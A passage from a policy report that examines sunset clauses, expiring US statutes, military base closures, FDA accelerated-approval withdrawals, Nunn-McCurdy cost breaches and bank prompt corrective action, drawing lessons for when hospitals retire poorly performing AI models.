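| Abolished, with functions transferred or merged | 54 | 9% |

The commission publishes no matching total for agencies continued. Subtraction leaves 507 reviews, but that is not a count of agencies continued, because many agencies have been reviewed several times and some bodies, such as river authorities, are reviewed without facing abolition. The figures for a single session are clearer. In 2007, the Legislature continued 14 agencies, abolished one outright, abolished another and moved its functions elsewhere, and extended one for two years, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

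Spread over a 12-year cycle, the Texas totals imply that an agency has about a 0.6% chance of ending each year, or 1.4% if transfers count. Lewis found a rate of 3.8% a year for US federal agencies, most of which faced no regular expiry date. The two counts use different definitions and cover different kinds of agency, so they can't show that sunset review protects agencies. But they make it unlikely that expiry by default is enough to make agencies short-lived.

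Even when a sunset clause abolishes an agency, much of the agency's work may continue. In 2025 the Texas Legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass a bill to continue it, after reviewers found that the agency had been passive in critical functions. A separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, so Texans could still buy tickets. Whether Texas honored its criterion depends on whether the criterion covers the agency, which expired on time, or the lottery, which continued. Rollbacks of AI models, discussed earlier, have the same ambiguity.

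Supporters of the Texas system would reply that ending agencies was never the main point. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the Legislature since 2001 have become law, and it estimates savings of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on its work. Those are the commission's own figures, but a deadline plausibly gets reforms passed that would otherwise wait for years. A hospital might benefit similarly from an expiry date on its alert model. The vendor would fix problems before each renewal, and the model might improve without anyone ever switching it off. Patients could benefit, but that would not show that the hospital is willing to withdraw a bad model.

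A deadline also gives power to people who want something else. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favors smaller government, complains that special interests use sunset bills to make government bigger because the bills are "must pass." In 2017, for example, the authority of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was about to expire. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held back the bill that would have extended it and four smaller boards in order to force a special session on other issues, including restrictions on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the Legislature extended the boards. Nobody seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors. An expiry threat of this kind isn't credible, so it serves mainly as leverage.

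### Ten expiring laws in one bill

Several German states put time limits on their own rules. Hesse limits most laws to seven years and some to ten, and exempts others. In 2023 the state government introduced a bill in the state parliament to extend seven provisions that would have expired at the end of the year (Hessischer Landtag, 2023). In 2025 another bill before the parliament did the same for ten more. Both bills described the provisions as still necessary and extended them with minor changes or none.

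The second bill passed quickly. Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2025) records that the legal affairs committee received it on June 24, considered it the same day and recommended passing it unchanged. The governing parties voted for it, two opposition parties voted against it, and the Greens abstained. It became law in September as the *Gesetz zur Verlängerung der Geltungsdauer und Änderung befristeter Rechtsvorschriften* (2025).

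A bill to extend expiring laws lists only the laws that the government wants to extend, so a renewal rate of 17 out of 17 would leave out any that it let lapse. This is the same denominator problem described at the start of the report. Neither bill therefore shows what share of Hesse's laws survive, and no reliable figure seems to exist. Freytag and Schuhmann looked at experience in many countries and concluded that reviews and deadlines mostly end in continuation or amendment, and only rarely in abolition.

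The Hessian bills are more useful for showing how renewal becomes routine. One of the ten laws in the 2025 bill is a 1998 law that applies Germany's national insolvency code within the state. Hesse could hardly let it lapse without leaving gaps in how its courts and agencies handle bankruptcies. If a legislature puts expiry dates on laws like that one, its members learn to expect extensions, and they can end up renewing a doubtful law in the same package. A hospital that renewed all its AI tools in a single annual vote would run the same risk, because most of the tools would deserve renewal and the sepsis alert with 19% precision could be renewed along with them.

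### Four American statutes

These general systems cover hundreds of rules, most of which nobody fights over. Four well-known US statutes show in more detail what happens when people care about the result. Each was set to expire on a fixed date unless Congress and the president acted.

The federal assault weapons ban, which Congress passed in 1994, prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic firearms and large-capacity magazines for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill that shielded gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. House leaders never brought a renewal to the floor, and the ban lapsed that September.

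No large agency program and no company's revenue depended on the ban. Any benefits were spread across the public, while gun makers and many gun owners stood to gain from its end. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper expected that renewing the ban would have a small effect on gun violence at best. The evaluation probably made little difference to the outcome, because the decisive Senate votes had come months earlier and followed the usual divisions over gun control.

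The default clearly mattered. A majority of the Senate voted to keep the ban, so a bill to repeal a permanent ban would almost certainly have failed in 2004.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers and set 16 of the new provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two allowed wiretaps that follow a target from phone to phone and orders for business records. Congress kept renewing those two together with a third, which allowed surveillance of "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

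Congress last renewed the three powers in a stopgap spending bill in November 2019, which extended them to March 15, 2020. Both chambers then passed versions of a longer renewal, but President Trump threatened a veto, the House gave up, and the powers lapsed. By then, losing them mattered less because the National Security Agency (NSA) had already shut down its phone records program, which relied on one of them, and the government had never used the lone wolf power. Agencies could also keep using all three in investigations begun before the lapse.

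In 2017, Republicans cut taxes on individuals until the end of 2025 and cut the corporate rate permanently. They were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but only if the bill doesn't increase deficits after its budget window, typically ten years. They ended the individual cuts early mainly to meet that condition, rather than because they doubted the policy.

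Most taxpayers would have owed more in 2026 if the tax cuts had expired. Republicans, who controlled both chambers and the White House, made the cuts permanent in July 2025 in a single bill that also contained much of the president's domestic agenda and raised the government's borrowing limit by $5 trillion. The vice president broke a tie in the Senate. A member who disliked some of the tax cuts would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop them.

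**Section 702** of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies can also end up collecting messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners. The program has very influential users. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that the government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to material that relies on this power.

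Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed anyway. Privacy advocates in both parties wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' information. In April 2026, Republican holdouts and Democrats in the House defeated both an unchanged 18-month extension and a five-year extension with some changes, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Congress passed short extensions instead. A three-year deal seemed possible until early June, when Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported the program refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice.

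CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate. On June 11 the House also failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the statute expired the next day.

The surveillance did not end when Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued under the statute remain in force until they expire. The court approved the latest ones on March 17, 2026, for a year, so collection can continue for about nine months after the lapse. Companies must still hand over data and face fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for stronger privacy protections,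 points out that Yahoo challenged a similar provision during a lapse in 2008 and lost.

By the definitions used earlier, Section 702 ended on time, because the wind-down was part of the law. But the wind-down also made the lapse much easier for members of Congress to accept, since they knew the agencies would lose almost nothing that week. The harder test comes on March 17, 2027, when the collection itself has to stop unless Congress acts.

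Supporters are trying to avoid that test. Republican Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, because he expects that Congress to insist on "a very different 702". The law was still lapsed on November 20, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described the opposition to a quick renewal. The administration may also be able to bypass Congress. In June, two Republican committee chairs urged it to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

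| Measure | Who relied on it | Bill that carried the renewal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | No large organized group | A gun-industry bill that the Senate could afford to reject | Lapsed in 2004 |
| 14 Patriot Act provisions | Investigators | A renewal bill for the whole package | Permanent in 2006 |
| Three remaining surveillance powers | Investigators, but less by 2020 | Spending bill in 2019; a separate bill in 2020 | Lapsed in 2020 |
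| 2017 individual tax cuts | Most taxpayers | The majority party's main bill | Permanent in 2025 |
| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies | Separate bills | Lapsed in 2026; collection can continue until March 2027 |

All of these measures had the same default, so the default can't explain why some lapsed and others didn't. The type of renewal bill seems to explain more. The measures that lapsed were up for renewal on their own or in a bill that Congress could do without. Reliance on a measure matters too, but Section 702 shows that it isn't enough to prevent a lapse when opponents can block renewal and the immediate damage is small. Five cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as which party held power. Still, a hospital could easily make the mistake of bundling its alert model's license into the contract for the whole patient records system, and it would then renew the license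 however poor the alerts were.

### How the base closure commissions worked

The United States eventually made military bases easier to close by bundling closures together and having them proceed by default. A base supports thousands of local jobs, so the area's members of Congress fight hard to keep it open. In 1977 Congress passed a law requiring advance notice and environmental studies before a closure. Opponents used those requirements to keep the Pentagon from closing any major base for more than a decade.

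Congress accepted a way out in 1988, when an independent commission drew up a list of closures. The Defense Secretary had to accept or reject the whole list. A 1990 law set up a more detailed procedure, which governed the rounds of 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005:

1. The Pentagon publishes its selection criteria and a forecast of the forces it will need. It then sends a list of proposed closures to an independent commission.
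2. The commission visits bases and holds public hearings. It can remove a base or add one if the Pentagon departed substantially from the criteria.
3. The president accepts or rejects the entire list. He may send it back once for changes. If he doesn't approve a list by the deadline, the round ends and every base stays open.
4. Congress has 45 days to pass a resolution rejecting the entire list. It can't amend the list, and the closures go ahead if it does nothing.
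5. The Pentagon has to start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

Military bases stay open by default if the president doesn't approve the closure list, but once the president approves it, they close unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Holding a single vote on the whole list is at least as important. Suppose a list names 30 bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. If members could vote on each base separately, the 30 members from those districts could promise to support one another and trade favors for more votes. With a single vote, they have to persuade almost 190 colleagues to give up all the savings to keep bases open in other people's districts. Each of the 30 can still vote against the list and tell voters at home that they fought it.

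Few other precommitted endings have been carried out as reliably as military base closures. Congress never blocked a closure list. The House rejected a resolution against the first by 381 votes to 43, and one against the last by 324 to 85. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases, and the 2005 round closed more than 20 others. The Pentagon finished nearly all of the closures within the legal deadlines, although cleaning up the land and finding new uses for it often took much longer.

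The commissions mostly moved the politics to an earlier stage. Communities hired consultants and lobbied the commissioners, sometimes successfully. In 2005 the commission took the submarine base at Groton, Connecticut, and Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota off the Pentagon's list. But a community had to argue that its base met the published criteria better than the Pentagon claimed, which is harder than trading votes.

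### What the closures cost and saved

Reliable closure doesn't prove that a base should have closed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the first four rounds of closures had saved a net total of about $29 billion by 2003 and would save about $7 billion a year after that.

The 2005 round did much worse. GAO found that its one-time costs rose from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion, largely because of construction. The expected savings over 20 years fell by 72%, to $9.9 billion. This round moved many units and offices between bases, which required new buildings at the receiving bases.

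GAO also objected to how the Pentagon counted savings. Nearly half of the yearly savings the Pentagon projected in 2005 came from military jobs at the affected bases, but the armed forces were not getting smaller, so most of those people would still draw a salary elsewhere. The Pentagon also left the cost of cleaning up pollution out of its comparisons, arguing that it had to clean up the bases whether or not they closed. That is reasonable as accounting, but a closure can force the work to happen sooner.

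Once Congress had let the 2005 list take effect, it had no easy way to stop individual closures when their costs rose. The feature that made the procedure good at carrying out decisions also made those decisions hard to reconsider. A supporter of flexible criteria could cite the 2005 round as an example of this problem.

Congress has not authorized another round since, although the Pentagon repeatedly asked for one in the 2010s and estimated in 2017 that about a fifth of its base capacity was surplus. The closure procedure starts only when Congress passes a law authorizing it, so when members were no longer willing to pass one, the default returned to keeping every base open.

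A hospital could adapt the base-closure process on a small scale. Once a year, its quality office would list every AI model that had failed its performance check. All the listed models would go offline after 30 days unless the board rejected the whole list in a single vote. A department that wanted to keep its own failing model would have to persuade the board to keep all the others too. This wouldn't help a hospital with only one or two failing models, and a model that was hurting patients would need to be taken offline sooner.

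### How much the default explains

The base closures come closest to a before-and-after test, because Congress closed almost no bases under one procedure and more than a hundred major ones under another. But the new default in Congress came with an independent commission and a single vote on the list, and the Cold War was ending, so more people agreed that some bases had to go. We can't know how many bases would have closed if Congress had kept the commission and the single vote but had to approve each list. I would guess a good many, since the votes were so lopsided, though some members may have voted for closure only because they knew the list would survive anyway.

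The sunset clauses are harder to interpret because legislators did not assign them at random. Hoffmann and Kullas note that legislators often use expiry dates as a compromise on controversial measures, or for experiments and emergencies. Such laws have more opponents than most and would be more likely to end even without a date, which makes sunset clauses look more effective than they are. The 2017 tax cuts have the opposite bias. The legislators who wrote them chose an expiry date for accounting reasons and hoped that a later Congress would remove it, so the renewal provides little evidence of how an expiry date affects a law that people have doubts about.

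General systems like those of Texas and Australia avoid part of this problem because they put dates on nearly everything. In Texas, 7% of reviews ended in the agency's outright abolition. Some of those agencies would have closed without a sunset law, so the default probably accounts for less than 7%. In Australia, 20% of instruments simply lapsed, and that figure is also an upper limit on the default's effect. Much of the gap between the two could be because agencies have staff and clients who will fight for them, while an old regulation may have neither.

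When a measure has strong opponents, the default can determine whether it survives. If the assault weapons ban and Section 702 had been permanent laws, they would almost certainly have stayed in force past their deadlines, because nobody had the votes to repeal them. The default makes almost no difference for a measure that nearly everyone relies on, such as a medical licensing board. A hospital's alert model probably falls in between, because a vendor and some nurses favor it while other staff are tired of false alarms.

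An expiry date on that model should therefore have the most effect if someone outside the committee must also approve the renewal, and if the renewal is decided separately from anything the hospital can't do without. A hospital group with 40 similar models could test the effect of an expiry date by giving one to a randomly chosen half and only a scheduled review to the rest. With 20 models in each group, only a large difference, such as nine withdrawals against two, would stand out from chance. The trial would still provide better evidence about defaults than fifty years of sunset laws have.

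## What drug approvals, weapons programs and bank closures show about who decides

Unlike a calendar deadline, most criteria for withdrawing AI systems require someone to measure the system and declare that it has failed. The draft clause for the sepsis alert gave that job to the hospital's director of quality. Three long-running US regimes, for drugs, weapons and banks, also define failure in advance. Each relies on a different kind of decision-maker, and their results have been very different.

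### Cancer drugs on conditional approval

The FDA normally approves a drug after trials show that it helps patients. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. This lets a company start selling a drug based on a surrogate measure, such as the share of patients whose tumors shrink, if the FDA thinks the measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company never finishes it, the law allows the FDA to withdraw the approval but doesn't require it to. Each approval covers one indication, the use of the drug against a particular disease, so a drug can lose one indication and stay on sale for others.

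*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31, and 34 were still open. Twelve of the 31 withdrawals were for lack of benefit and ten were for concerns about safety or effectiveness. The other nine happened because nobody had produced the confirmatory data, so they resemble withdrawals under a non-compliance criterion.

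The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, but withdrawal took far longer if the confirmatory trial was not under way when the FDA approved the drug. The table combines these figures with those in Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers the same number of conversions. Subtracting the 2025 paper's counts from the first study's totals gives the number of withdrawals in each column.

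| | Trial under way at approval | Trial not under way |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 81 | 21 |
| Withdrawn | 19 | 12 |
| Share withdrawn | 19% | 36% |
| Median time to conversion | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Median time to withdrawal | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

A late start seems to roughly double the wait for an answer, whatever the answer is. But the right-hand column has only 12 withdrawals, and companies may start late because a drug is hard to test. The medians also leave out the 34 open indications, which had all been waiting at least a year and a half, so the typical wait is probably longer than the table shows.

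A hospital could apply this by recording which alerts are correct before it shows any to nurses. If it works out how to collect the data only after launch, the model may run for years before anyone checks it.

Drug companies often finish their confirmatory trials late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals, for all diseases, with unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Over four years, Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

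*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) is a more recent count that covers only cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group. It found that 67 of 161 such US approvals were still unresolved in August 2025 and 23 had ended in withdrawal. China had withdrawn two of 105. Many of China's approvals are recent, but even among the 38 indications approved in both countries, the US had withdrawn four and China one.

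### How many failed drugs left the market

The figure of 31 withdrawals out of 167 understates how often the FDA follows through, because most of those drugs never failed a trial. The more useful denominator is the number of indications whose confirmatory trial failed.

Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), writing in the *BMJ*, found 18 cancer indications whose trials had missed their main goal. Companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one, and six were still on the drugs' labels. The share removed, 12 of 18 or 67%, is a much better record than 19%, but it doesn't measure how quickly they were removed. Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals came in 2021 alone, after the FDA had begun pressing companies about approvals with failed trials.

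That timing is informative because the law had not yet changed. Tibau and colleagues note that 24 of the 31 withdrawals came in the most recent five years. The growing number of approvals must explain part of the increase, but the FDA's decision to start asking probably also contributed.

Some of the drugs that stayed on the market may have deserved to stay. In April 2021 the FDA asked outside advisers about six indications still on the market after disappointing trials, and the advisers voted to keep four. The maker of two of those four later withdrew them. The FDA eventually gave the other two regular approval for narrower groups of patients, much as it had brought natalizumab back for a narrower group. A missed goal in one trial is strong evidence against a drug, but it can mean the company tested the drug in the wrong patients or against an unusually good alternative.

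Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and keep a drug because it passed an undemanding test. Tibau and colleagues found that only 34 of the 102 conversions rested on a trial showing that patients lived longer, and that 23 of the 98 trials they could rate showed low clinical benefit. Longer survival is hard to demonstrate when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug as their cancer advances, so the drugs in the other 68 conversions may still work. But a regulator that accepts a second surrogate measure as confirmation will have fewer failures to act on. A hospital could similarly let its alert model pass on AUC when its precision was too low.

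### Two companies that refused to withdraw

Most companies give up an indication when the FDA asks. The exceptions show what the FDA had to do when a company refused.

Avastin, a cancer drug from Genentech, received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. In the first trial it delayed tumor growth by about five and a half months. In later trials the delay was between one and three months, and patients did not live longer. Avastin can also cause serious bleeding and holes in the bowel. The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 against the breast cancer approval in July 2010, and that December the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing it. Genentech demanded a hearing and lost 6 to 0 in June 2011. The FDA's commissioner revoked the breast cancer approval that November.

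European regulators looked at similar evidence and kept Avastin approved for breast cancer in combination with one chemotherapy drug, so Genentech's position wasn't absurd. As with the Texas lottery, withdrawing permission in the US didn't completely end the use. The drug stayed on the US market for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer if an insurer would pay.

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, took much longer. The FDA approved it in February 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women arrived in March 2019. Of the women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo. That October, an advisory panel voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, but the hearing didn't take place until October 2022, when the advisers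 voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug. The FDA withdrew it in April 2023, four years after the results.

The company argued that most of the women in the trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women who used the drug. This was a reasonable scientific objection, but the company could keep selling the drug while it argued, so it had little reason to hurry. The makers of natalizumab, by contrast, made their case while the drug was off the market.

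Congress changed the procedure in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards, as Tibau and colleagues explain. Companies must report on their trials twice a year. The law also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter process in which the company can meet the commissioner or a delegate, appeal in writing and, in some cases, ask for an advisory panel.

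The first drug to go through the new process was Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. A confirmatory trial had raised concern that patients on Pepaxto died sooner than those on an older drug. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it about seven months later, in February 2024. Makena's withdrawal took 30 months and Avastin's took 11. The delegate who decided the Pepaxto appeal headed a different FDA center from the one that proposed the withdrawal. Pepaxto was an easy first test, though, because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, and a company defending a billion-dollar product may use every step that remains in the process.

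### Weapons that cost too much

Weapons programs have a more precise trigger than drugs do. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, which Congress passed in 1982, applies to the Pentagon's largest purchases and measures the cost per unit against a baseline set near the start of the program. A breach is "significant" when unit cost rises at least 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one, and "critical" when it rises at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original. A significant breach only obliges the Pentagon to notify Congress, while a critical breach puts the program at risk.

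The original baseline became part of the test in 2006 because the Pentagon had been able to avoid breaches by adopting a new baseline. Suppose an aircraft has a baseline of $100 million and its cost rises by 20% three times, to $173 million. After each of the first two rises, the Pentagon makes the higher cost the new baseline. No single rise reaches 25%, so the program would never have had what is now a critical breach under the old rule, but it has one under the 2006 rule because its cost is 73% above the original baseline.

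GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) reports 17 breaches in the first set of program reports under the new rule, 13 of them against the original baseline. The programs' costs had already been growing, but re-baselining had hidden the growth.

After a critical breach, however, the Pentagon may revise even the original baseline, and a surviving program's later overruns are then measured against the new one. That is sensible if the old estimate has become meaningless, but it can make each later overrun look small.

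In 2009 Congress went further and required the defense secretary to terminate any program with a critical breach unless the secretary certifies five things:

1. The program is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would do the job.
3. The new cost estimate is reasonable.
4. The program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its management can control further costs.

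As with a sunset clause, the program ends if nobody acts, but the person who must act to continue it works for the department that wants the weapon.

### How often a breach ends a program

GAO counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programs from 1997 to 2009. Two programs, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense program, were not recertified. GAO named five other programs that the Pentagon also terminated, but it could not tell whether the breaches were the reason.

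*The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, lists 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. It names four programs the Pentagon cancelled after critical breaches: the two GAO named, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a military radio. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, counts all four among the 37, but only three belong there because the Navy program ended in 2001.

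GAO's figures for 1997 to 2006 and the later list together include 53 critical breaches and four cancellations, a cancellation rate of about 8%. Counting the remaining four programs that GAO was unsure about as cancellations would raise the rate to at most 15%. Either way, the Pentagon continued the great majority of programs with critical breaches.

The presumption of termination introduced in 2009 made no obvious difference. Three of the 33 critical breaches before 2009 led to cancellation, compared with one of the 20 from 2009 to 2015. The Pentagon cancelled the VH-71 in 2009 over a 2008 breach; counting it in the later period changes the figures to two of 32 and two of 21. These numbers are too small to detect a modest change, but if the presumption had real force, the cancellation rate should have risen sharply.

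Breaches did become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with 5.7 in the earlier period. Perhaps program managers took more care because even a program that survives the process loses an earlier approval and has to restructure. But the 2016 report also mentions tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programs. The Act does not cover some programs, including those of the Missile Defense Agency, according to GAO in 2011.

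Managers can also change the program to stay under the limit. The Marine Corps reportedly cut an order for one type of attack helicopter from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". The smaller order reduced the total bill, but Congress did not receive the warning that a breach would have triggered.

### When the trigger measures the wrong thing

Unit cost can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. The Air Force planned to buy 24,000 small guided bombs, then decided it needed only 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the Act's main measure also includes development costs, which were spread over about half as many bombs, so unit cost rose 17% and the program breached the Act's limit. For the same reason, the unit cost of the Excalibur artillery shell nearly tripled after the Army cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264, although the total cost fell by 36%.

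If breaches like these are common, officials will reasonably treat a breach as a technicality, just as the hospital committee would after several false triggers. Congress responded in 2012 with an exception that lets some programs keep their earlier approval if a change in quantity caused the breach.

Programs can use an excuse of this kind even when it doesn't apply. The Army attributed a breach in the Apache helicopter program to its decision to add 56 newly built aircraft. A review of the causes found that, based on independent cost estimates, the program would have had a critical breach even without them. This is a good reason to have someone outside the program do the calculation, even if someone else decides how to respond.

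The process is also slow. According to the Congressional Research Service, up to 255 days can pass between the day a manager first has reason to suspect a critical breach and the day the secretary certifies the program. By then the Pentagon may already be building the weapon. Twenty of the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015 came in the production phase, when much of the money has been spent and canceling the program saves less.

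### The Sentinel missile and the GPS ground system

The Air Force is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III, which dates from the 1970s. In January 2024 it told Congress that the program had a critical cost breach. That July, the Department of Defense put the cost of a modified program at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, and certified it to continue.

William LaPlante, the under secretary who signed the certification, had led the review and was also responsible for approving the program's progress from one stage to the next. A review by someone in that role could hardly settle whether the program should continue, and almost any nuclear weapon would meet the requirement of being "essential to national security." LaPlante may well have been right, since the United States has decided to keep land-based nuclear missiles and the old ones are wearing out.

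Along with the certification, LaPlante revoked Sentinel's approval to be in full development and ordered a restructuring, so the trigger in effect required a better plan. The Air Force has since abandoned its plan to reuse the old silos and now intends to build 450 new ones, up to 120 of them on land it would have to buy (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The first test flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028 (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). In February the Air Force expected to regain its development approval by the end of 2026 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

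A better plan doesn't always save a program. NUDT PNT Lab (2026), a navigation laboratory at a Chinese military university, reports that the Air Force declared a critical breach in OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, on June 30, 2016, and that the program was recertified that October with at least two more years to finish. The contractor, Raytheon, was originally due to deliver the system in 2016, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

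The Pentagon finally cancelled OCX, the next-generation GPS ground control program, on April 17, 2026, after testing revealed failures that it and Raytheon couldn't fix in time (Inside GNSS, *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion*). Inside GNSS puts the spending at $6.27 billion, while GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion. The Space Force will upgrade the existing ground system instead.

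The Pentagon canceled OCX almost ten years after the program's 2016 cost breach. It did so once it had lost confidence in the program and had another way to run the satellites; the breach alone had not been enough. Nobody could have been sure in 2016 that OCX would fail, and some certified programs do deliver.

POGO calls certification a "box-checking exercise" and wants Congress to approve any program that continues after a critical breach. That would add a second decision-maker, as a hard sunset does. However, members of Congress often want the factory jobs at least as much as the Pentagon wants the weapon, and they could include the approval in the annual defense bill. A separate vote on each program would be a stronger safeguard.

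### Closing a bank within 90 days

Bank regulators once had the same freedom to wait. In the 1980s they let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and many lost more money. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything it had and paid its debts.

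The law uses several measures of capital. In simplified form, with the thresholds for capital as a share of total assets that applied during the 2008 crisis, it worked like this:

| Capital ratio | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalized | No special restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalized | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Below 4% | Undercapitalized | The bank must submit a plan to raise capital, and its growth is limited |
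| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalized | Regulators must impose tougher measures, such as a sale of shares or new management |
| 2% or less | Critically undercapitalized | Regulators must normally close the bank within 90 days |

The withdrawal criterion in the last row leaves very little room for argument. A regulator can choose something other than closure only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees. The regulator must document why the alternative would work better and reconsider the decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized after about a year, it can stay open only if it has positive net worth, is following its plan and has improving finances, and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

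The FDIC insures deposits, so it pays when a failed bank can't. An official who wants to grant a bank more time needs the consent of the FDIC, which will bear much of the loss if the bank gets worse. Weapons programs have no such agency. The consent requirement is a weaker check for some smaller banks, because the FDIC is also their main federal regulator and can end up judging its own supervision.

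Closing a bank is also easier than it sounds, because the FDIC usually finds a buyer in advance, closes the failed bank on a Friday and lets customers use their accounts again by Monday. Shareholders lose their money, but most depositors have little disruption.

### A trigger that fires too late

The 2008 financial crisis tested the rule on a large scale. In 2011 the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve jointly reviewed how regulators had applied the law. They concluded that regulators had generally implemented it properly and had closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly. Even so, the almost 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013 cost the insurance fund about $73 billion.

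GAO reached a similar conclusion that year. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of falling capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, those losses were about as big as those from failed banks that never went through the process.

If a bank's books were accurate, closing it when its capital fell to 2% of its assets would cost the deposit insurance fund almost nothing. Suppose a bank reports $1 billion in assets and owes depositors $980 million, which leaves $20 million in capital, and regulators close it on time. If many of its loans went to property developers who are about to default, and its assets are really worth $850 million, the fund is short by $130 million even though everyone followed the rule.

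Capital falls only after a bank's problems have been developing for some time. A bank writes down a loan once the borrower is clearly in trouble, and its managers have a strong incentive to delay doing so. Examiners had often noticed bad lending or weak management well before capital fell, according to the inspectors general, but the mandatory steps depended on capital.

Even the capital figure could be manipulated. In May 2008 the savings bank IndyMac received only $18 million from its parent company, but its regulator let it record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank in the top category on paper. In the terms used earlier, the regulator had defined the trigger away. IndyMac failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating.

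Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category when it collapsed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning without relying on the 2% capital trigger.

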